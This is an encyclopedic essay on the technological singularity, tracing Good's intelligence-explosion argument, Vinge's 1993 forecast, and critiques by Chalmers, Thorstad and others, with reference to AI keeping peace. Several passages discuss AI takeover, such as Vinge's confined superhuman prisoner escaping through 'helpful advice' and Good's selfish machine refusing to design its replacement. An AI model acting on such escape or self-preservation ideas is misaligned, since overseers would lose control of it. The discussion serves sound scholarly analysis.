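# The technological singularity and the prospect of a self-improving AI as the dominant actor in human affairs

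## What the singularity hypothesis claims and how it bears on war and peace

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and ordinary forecasts of human affairs no longer work. The idea bears on war and peace because a machine far ahead of everyone else, or the company or state that owned it, might be strong enough to stop others from fighting, but that strength would also make it very hard to resist.

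The term "singularity" is older than the debate about AI. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives an early example from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term, later explained his choice. In mathematics a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and in physics it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) adds that nothing has to become infinite. In a narrower mathematical sense, a singularity is a property of an equation, a point in finite time at which a modelled quantity rises without limit. Sandberg complains that people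 confuse this with the technological singularity and then dismiss the whole idea as physically impossible.

### Three meanings

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One of them, the moment when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, is nearly the opposite of the others. He sorted the main meanings into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made much the same division two years earlier, in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he founded. He gave each meaning a modest core claim and a strong one.

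*Accelerating change* is the view that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In its strong form, which Yudkowsky associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict roughly when a given invention will arrive.

Vinge's *event horizon* thesis is about prediction. Human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and a future shaped by better minds would differ in kind. In the strong form of the thesis, such a future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, for example, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

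The *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence also speeds up its own improvement. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. In its strong form, the argument holds that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces minds far more intelligent than humans before physical limits stop it.

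Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law (the long, steady growth in the power of computer chips) to 2099 assumes that prediction still works after superhuman minds arrive and that those minds don't speed up that growth.

The distinction matters in practice in 2026 because several prominent people now say that the singularity has begun. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, lists Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe, who dated it to January 1. Stripe's evidence is that the number of companies incorporating through one of its services more than doubled, and that new customers were earning more than the previous year's had at the same stage. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses the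 term in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* to mean that AI is speeding up science so much that people struggle to keep pace. His grounds are better than Stripe's, since he can point to mathematical results in which AI supplied the core insight. Both claims are mostly about accelerating change, and could be true even if no AI ever designed its own successor and no country or company got far ahead of the rest.

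For a dominant actor one needs the intelligence explosion, or something very like it, and that is the meaning the following sections pursue.

### Self-improvement, superintelligence and alignment

Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Some companies use the phrase whenever AI helps improve models, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process, according to Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the agency that the weaker kind has gone on for years, since programmers already use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor on its own, and says that no such system exists yet. Much of the disagreement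 over whether self-improvement has started comes from these different definitions. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up, so that years of progress take months or less.

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A program that is superhuman at only one thing, such as the board game Go, does not qualify. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition than most writers do. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had 2010 technology and ten years to spend on a single problem, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They stress that it would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful, because the laws of physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would limit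 it too.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its makers or users intend. Alignment is separate from capability. It is also separate from goodness, since an AI that faithfully served a government bent on conquest would be well aligned with that government.

In December 2026, AI is already helping to improve AI, under human direction. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. According to Anthropic's own figures from September, its Claude models led 26% of the company's model research and development, with people supervising.

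### The chain of claims

Five claims connect AI research to world peace:

1. Machines reach human skill at AI research.
2. Those machines improve their successors.
3. The improvement speeds up.
4. One system, or its owner, gains a decisive lead over everyone else.
5. That actor can impose or guarantee peace.

Each claim can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, should put the chance that they all hold at about one in three. A claim's failure is not necessarily good news, because some failures would leave the world worse off than if every claim held.

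AI research requires both the skill to carry out experiments that somebody else has specified and the judgement to decide which problems matter and which results to trust. Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out such experiments. To test a small part of the judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a human researcher had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate model, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers. By April 2026 the best model's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models came out ahead only about 20% of the time. Anthropic responds that great ideas are rare in AI anyway, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that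 is right, machines with mediocre judgement could still do most of the research, though people would go on choosing its direction.

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which sufficiently skilled AI systems could improve the next generation: writing better code and designs, producing better training material, and dividing work among many specialised agents to free resources for further growth. All three require a way to tell improvements from mistakes. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman play at chess and Go by learning from its own games, where the rules determined who had won. Most research has no such rules for judging success. Genewein and colleagues regard this as one of the most plausible practical barriers, because without feedback that grows as fast as the systems do, self-improvement might stall or even make the systems worse.

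AI could keep improving itself without the improvement speeding up. Better AI adds research effort, but each further advance may take more effort to find, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. Genewein and colleagues note that the difference is hard to measure early in the process. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a job that have not sped up also limit the pace of the whole. If writing code took half the time of a project and now took none, the project would finish only twice as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much of it. Running experiments and building chip factories also take time.

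These delays matter more for some routes than for others. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip designs and other chip technology, or expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be the first that AI takes over. The production loop has the longest because it needs new factories. If better software cannot sustain an explosion by itself, software and chip technology together still might, so a weak software loop could mean either a slower explosion or none.

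Real growth would almost certainly level off. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn it into an S-curve long before any quantity approached infinity. For politics, the level at which growth flattens matters more than the fact that it does, because an AI that plateaued far above human ability would already have changed who holds power.

Unlike the earlier steps, the step from fast progress to a decisive lead depends on the position of rivals as well as on the technology. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one entity or small group takes off, from a global one that carries the whole economy along and might leave everyone's relative strength roughly where it was. Speed also matters. Vinge contrasted a "soft takeoff" lasting years with a "hard takeoff" that might take less than 100 hours and give no clear warning. Competitors would have time to copy, steal or catch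 up only in a soft takeoff. Vinge listed "the chaotic climax of a military arms race" among the ways a hard takeoff might come about. If the first three claims hold and this one fails, several rival states or companies will have superhuman AI at about the same time, with their old quarrels unresolved, which may well be more dangerous than if one of the earlier claims had failed.

Finally, an actor with a decisive lead might be able to impose peace, but it would also have to want peace and keep wanting it. It would have to deal with a world that moves more slowly than computers; as Anthropic notes, more intelligence cannot make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. Even an actor strong enough to disarm every army might find it much harder to produce a settlement that people accepted, and it might have little reason to try.

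### What an AI could do for peace

The last claim attracts interest because of two old and opposed views of war. The first is that only a power above states can end war, because states that answer to nobody cannot rely on each other's promises. The second is that such a power would itself be the greatest danger, because nobody would be left to check or remove it.

An AI's role determines how far it would be such a power. As a *mediator*, it would help hostile parties find terms that both prefer to fighting. It could propose compromises or work out what each side would lose under a ceasefire line, and either side could ignore it. An AI could fill this role without a lead over anyone else and without an intelligence explosion.

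A *verifier* would check whether the parties were keeping an agreement, for instance by analyzing satellite images and sensor data. It would need access to things that governments prefer to hide, and each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it. Limits on AI itself would also be hard to verify. Discussing a possible international pause in AI development, Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the computers involved have many innocent uses. It adds that earlier arms-control treaties took decades to develop their inspection systems and the trust behind them.

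An *enforcer* would punish violations of rules that the states had written. It would need substantial power, because an enforcer that the strongest signatory could defeat or switch off would deter only weaker states. A *ruler* would also write the rules. This arrangement would be a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, though that agency could also be a state or an alliance.

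An AI enforcer would differ from an AI ruler in having a mandate, which a ruler does not need. But if no state could resist the AI, it would remain an enforcer only as long as it kept to that mandate, and the states that set it up could not force it to. They would depend entirely on having aligned it correctly beforehand.

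## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Others had already predicted that machines would overtake humans, but Good gave a reason why their lead would then keep growing.

### Forerunners

In a 1951 talk, Turing predicted that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks 2019) quotes another warning from that year, in which Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, the human species ought to feel "greatly humbled". Turing does not suggest in either passage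 that the machines would get ahead by designing cleverer machines.

Ulam recalled von Neumann describing a "singularity" beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue", but that account also had no such mechanism. Vinge quoted the passage in *The coming technological singularity* (1993) and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, without any superhuman intellect.

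Good first described the mechanism in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposes that somebody has built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and puts it to work designing a better one. He writes that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings", which people today would call an alignment problem.

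Good also expected little warning. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a short period between having no very good machine and having a great many superb ones. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Contrary to his prediction, AI systems became useful well before they were near ultraintelligent, and companies have been selling them for years.

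### The 1965 argument

The famous version of the argument appeared seven years after the lecture, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

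Good attached a condition that many people who quote him drop, which was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, according to the fuller quotation in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post on the paper. The condition is partly circular, because people could rely on the machine's advice about controlling it only if they had already established, without its help, that it was honest and willing to be controlled.

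Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. That was a sound guess, since the leading AI companies now build neural networks. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

Good thought an extraordinary artificial mind would cost little more than an ordinary one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine was possible at all, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He had made a similar argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), starting from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could get to a human baby at many times the expense,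 and then to "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The estimate is plausible as far as Newton, whose brain was not much bigger than anyone else's, but there are no examples beyond him from which to estimate the cost of going further.

### What most quotations leave out

The paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers on the singularity almost always omit this sentence. He reads it as a product of the Cold War. Good had seen early computers help to defeat Germany, and in the early 1960s he faced problems such as nuclear weapons that seemed to need better thinking than people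 could supply. The sentence changes the paper's practical lesson, because if survival depends on building the machine early, delay is dangerous and a government might reasonably accept a good deal of risk to build it.

In the 1965 paper, Good says only that the machines would create social problems and might also be able to solve them. He had been more specific in 1962, when he wrote that properly motivated machines could make useful "political and economic suggestions". They would need to, because they would eliminate disease, which would cause overpopulation, and produce efficient robots, which would cause unemployment. He added, half-jokingly, that people would listen if the suggestions were sensible and came out of sufficiently impressive boxes.

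The same chapter contains one of the earliest proposals for an AI that keeps the peace. Good thought there should eventually be only one of these machines, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, where they would "presumably decide" to join themselves into one. He wrote that this was a possible route to world government.

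Good's whole argument here depends on the word "presumably". Two machines that faithfully served hostile governments would continue the governments' conflict, and greater intelligence would make each of them better at it. They might merge if their aims already matched, or if each side stood to gain and could trust the other to follow through, but under those conditions the governments could have made peace themselves. Control by the United Nations doesn't solve the problem either, because Good doesn't explain how the United Nations would control a machine more intelligent than everyone in it.

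Good's dates were wrong. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, a forecast quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. These misses count against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but they aren't evidence about what would happen after somebody built it.

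Late in life Good changed his mind about the outcome. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony, and his long-time assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat. In it Good recalled his sentence about survival and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he compared human beings to lemmings.

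Good seems to have still believed in the intelligence explosion but given up on the docile machine. He blamed rivalry between countries, which in 1962 he had expected the machines to end. A few playful lines of autobiography are weak evidence of what he had worked out, though, and he gave no new argument.

### The argument in numbered premises

Written out in full, Good's argument has more steps than his paragraph does:

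1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better machine than itself.
4. *Unstated:* Design skill is part of general intelligence, so that each more intelligent machine is also a better designer.
5. *Unstated:* Better designers make proportionally better designs.
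6. *Unstated:* No resource runs out first, whether computing power, energy, data, money or time.
7. So each machine designs a better one, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Premise 4 is true of the first machine because that machine is defined as better than people at every intellectual activity. It could fail for later machines. A successor might be much better at medicine or conversation but no better at designing machines, and the loop would then stop.

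Step 3 also has a hidden difficulty, because Good compares his machine with any single man, whereas large organisations build AI systems. A machine somewhat better than the best engineer in a laboratory might be unable to improve on what the whole laboratory had achieved. Running thousands of copies would close the gap only if copies of one machine could combine their abilities as different people do.

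### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument so that anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so he could be right even if no change were sudden enough to put one country far ahead of the rest.

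He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The second premise depends on how people create AI, because some methods can't be extended to produce greater intelligence. For example, making a more exact copy of a human brain doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning, the method that has since succeeded, can be extended by improving the learning algorithm or letting it learn for longer.

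The third premise is Good's loop. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. If every system can make a successor that surpasses it by at least δ, enough steps lead to AI++. To ensure the steps add up to a large increase, he allows δ to be a ratio, so that each system might be 1.1 times as intelligent as the last.

Good's argument works only if we accept what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. If a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for those hundred steps in one line of machines.

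He also shows that the argument does not depend on the notion of intelligence, which many people distrust. It requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and other capacities that increase with it.

### A loop that fades and a loop that runs away

In Chalmers's example of how proportionality can fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows this pattern and three others, each starting with a designer that scores 100.

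| Gain in each generation | Score after 5 generations | Score after 10 | Generations needed to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 120.6 | 121.3 | Never: the limit is about 121.4 |
| Shrinks more slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 124.8 | 133.0 | About 60 billion billion |
| Stays at 10% | 161.1 | 259.4 | 49 |
| Grows by a tenth each time: 10%, 11%, 12.1%… | 177.8 | 435.7 | 20 |

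In the first row, every machine is better than the one before, without end, but the total improvement is only about a fifth. Good therefore has to show more than that each machine can design a better one. The second row has no ceiling, but it would be of no practical interest. The third is Chalmers's proportionality thesis and gives ordinary exponential growth. The fourth grows faster than exponentially. The first three gains in the top two rows are so similar that an observer with imperfect measurements could hardly tell the two processes apart.

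The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that his definitions exclude such a series because every step must be at least δ. This answers the logical objection but gives no reason to expect real machines to follow the third row rather than the first.

The table counts generations, but the political effects depend on how long each generation takes. At one year per generation, the third row takes 49 years to multiply the score a hundredfold, enough time for rivals to copy everything. At one month per generation, it takes about four years. If each machine were also twice as fast as its predecessor, generations would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and an infinite number would fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that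 a mathematical singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains to add up without limit. Chalmers accepts that physics forbids the infinite version. Even the finite version requires generations to keep getting shorter, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. Checking that a new system is better may also require more and more resources.

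### Does intelligence bring design skill?

Chalmers argues only briefly for proportionality. He suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of more than 10%. He adds that even among humans, a relatively small difference in design capacity can matter a great deal, since Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance.

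The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this example. It comes from the first days of computing, when easy discoveries still remained, so it can't show that gains stay high after many rounds of improvement. It also conflates intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And if Turing differed from them in design capacity, his achievement is a reason to think that the difference was large. I think both criticisms of the example succeed, though they leave the thesis itself undecided.

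More recent evidence on premise 4 is mixed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the human authors graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering, but they chose hypotheses badly and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. Salvaggio's explanation is that companies train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, so progress there need not carry over to deciding what is worth trying. Results like these date quickly, but they show that a machine can be good at some of the skills Good grouped together as "intellectual activities" and bad at others, including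 one that the loop requires.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level. He raises five objections to the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing as predicted.

He begins by placing the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that fast growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. Fast growth is common but rarely continues that far, so the prediction needs strong evidence. His example is world population, which rose so steeply in the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 showed it becoming infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

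Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easier discoveries first. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that an artificial researcher would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever is working on it.

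This bears directly on premise 5, but chips kept improving exponentially throughout that period because companies and governments added enough researchers and money to make up for the falling productivity. Human societies can't keep adding more indefinitely. In Good's loop, though, the research produces more and better researchers, so falling productivity alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Thorstad's third and fourth objections concern premise 6. The third is the kind of bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes, and he names mining, factory construction and power generation as possible examples. The fourth is physical limits, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers concedes that limits exist but thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near them, a view compatible with Thorstad's.

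Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

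How much this weakens Good's argument depends on how intelligence is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already noticed the general problem that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. The useful measure for Good's purposes is how much a better machine speeds up the making of the next one, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings capture.

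### The replies

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought answered the critics in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They offer evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate in support of the strong version.

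Their model treats twice the computing power as roughly twice the number of AI researchers. A reader of their online announcement objected that identical copies are a poor substitute for different people, who bring different training and ideas. In reply, one of the pair imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. Her copies could retrain and take up separate problems, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring engineers would have to settle for weaker ones. The reader accepted this for a few Avas but thought a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory" in which every blind spot became permanent. The question remains unsettled, and whether the gap in Good's third step closes depends on the answer. If copies were still useful in the millions, a laboratory would have more researchers than any country has, rather than just some extra staff.

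*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change what AI systems can do fast enough to matter for safety. The debate over Good's argument seems to support roughly the same conclusion. His word "unquestionably" is unsupported because the argument's unstated premises are open questions of fact. Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but a period of much faster progress could do a great deal of harm even if it stopped far short of that.

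Conceding that growth would be slower weakens the case that one machine will dominate the world because, as Thorstad notes, slower growth leaves rivals able to compete.

### Choosing not to continue

Even if all the premises hold, the loop continues only if people or machines actually build each new system. Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for whatever prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People might lose interest in building AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might decline to build a successor. He thinks the motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion.

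Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead. An AI+ could also prevent others from going further. Chalmers observes that if the first AI+ greatly valued creating still greater ones, an intelligence explosion might be inevitable, but if an AI+ with that value came later, other AI+ systems might hold it back.

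A conversation Chalmers had with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, makes a government ban look less likely. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, despite the risks, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first. Their reasoning reflects the competition that Good blamed in 1998.

Chalmers raises one more obstacle, which matters more for peace than for the explosion itself. The capacities that amplify themselves may grow without improving the ones people care about, and his examples of these include the abilities to wage war and to make peace. A machine that designs better machines might be skilled at both, or at only one of them. Good assumed that his two machines would be skilled at making peace.

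## Vernor Vinge's forecast of the singularity, 1993

Good argued about what an ultraintelligent machine would do if somebody built one. Vinge turned that argument into a forecast of the course of history, with dates, early signs and a reason nobody could prevent the singularity. The idea troubled him partly because he wrote science fiction.

Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put it into print in January 1983, in a 900-word column for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as impossible to see into as the center of a black hole. He thought this already troubled science-fiction writers, because anyone who wanted to set an intelligible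 story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge gave the full version at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The coming technological singularity* he describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a single mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman themselves. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

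The first three routes depend largely on computer hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

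At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants expected hardware to match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range is nearly the same. The similarity is odd, because he also expected the software to need many false starts, and thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only once hardware was well beyond the brain's level. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could have left the computers of 1992 ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never happen, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips and hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s.

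Vinge based his expectation of a sudden change on an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals, and would build their own successors in less and less time. Vinge thought the human era might end within a month or two of the first such machine, or even a day or two. The trigger might surprise the researchers, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". The analogy is better evidence for a large gain in speed than for a change within days, since the human lead over other animals took many thousands of years to show.

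Vinge expected that before the singularity, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" arrived. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

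### The claim that nobody can see past it

Vinge wrote that the singularity is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He went further in an interview with *Wired*, saying that things would be "completely unknowable" afterwards. Elon University's collection of predictions dates the interview to January 1995.

Vinge's 1993 essay includes several guesses about the world after the singularity, some of them grim. Humanity might become extinct. Minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones, with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. Vinge also complained that I. J. Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his argument, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The best he could offer instead was a rule he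 remembered Good proposing, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted it was hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

### Why competition would make it inevitable

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear" of it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A state or company that gives up an advance loses ground to one that does not, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

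This argument works even if nobody wants a superhuman machine. It requires only that each step toward one benefits whoever takes it, that several parties can take it, and that none of them can rely on the others to hold back. One actor with a very large lead could stop without being overtaken, and so could rivals bound by a treaty they could enforce.

The argument is hard to reconcile with Vinge's claim that the machine would be nobody's tool. If he was right, winning the race would gain the winner nothing, and a government that believed him would have no reason to take the final step. The two claims are compatible if nobody can tell which step is the final one. Vinge probably believed this, since he expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers. Competitors would keep taking steps of the kind that had always helped them before, until one produced a machine that none of them could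 use as a tool.

In 1998, replying to critics, Vinge described the case he feared most. Two states run military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever finishes first will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". The states take those risks because they believe finishing first is decisive, so the belief could be just as dangerous if it were false.

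### Confinement, rules and amplified people

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed physically confining superhuman machines, or building rules into them, so that people could safely examine and use their results. In response, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge thought the prisoner, given several years of their own time, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

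The masters could stop the machine while they studied each piece of advice, an advantage the story leaves out. But they would still have to judge ideas they could not have had themselves, and the machine would be useless if nobody dared to follow its advice.

Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce a human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. The prisoner in the house, his example in arguing against confinement, is only weakly superhuman and so should be easier to confine than a strongly superhuman mind.

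Vinge objected to built-in rules because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so rivals would prefer the more dangerous version. The same objection applies to an AI built to keep the peace. If Vinge was right, an AI that kept the peace under strict rules would be weaker than an unrestricted rival unless it started with a large lead.

Vinge was more hopeful about what he called intelligence amplification, meaning better ways for people to think with computers and with each other. He thought it was probably a much easier route to superhuman ability than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. A person with a PhD and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. His suggestions ranged from chess tournaments for teams of humans and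 computers to brain implants that would let stroke victims communicate at 100 bits per second. He expected the internet to progress fastest.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but he concluded that he couldn't promise it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. He also warned that software for running meetings, if used in politics, would enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

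### Hanson's discussion

The most careful early criticism came from *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. He thought conversations on the subject wandered too much to test the concept, so he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on a mailing list for two weeks in September 1998.

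Hanson doubted the speed of the change. He argued that cheaper or faster thinking would lower the cost of some kinds of production and so cause a one-time jump in world output, but would not necessarily make output keep growing faster afterwards. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design problems had grown harder too. The philosopher Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", added that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower organisations.

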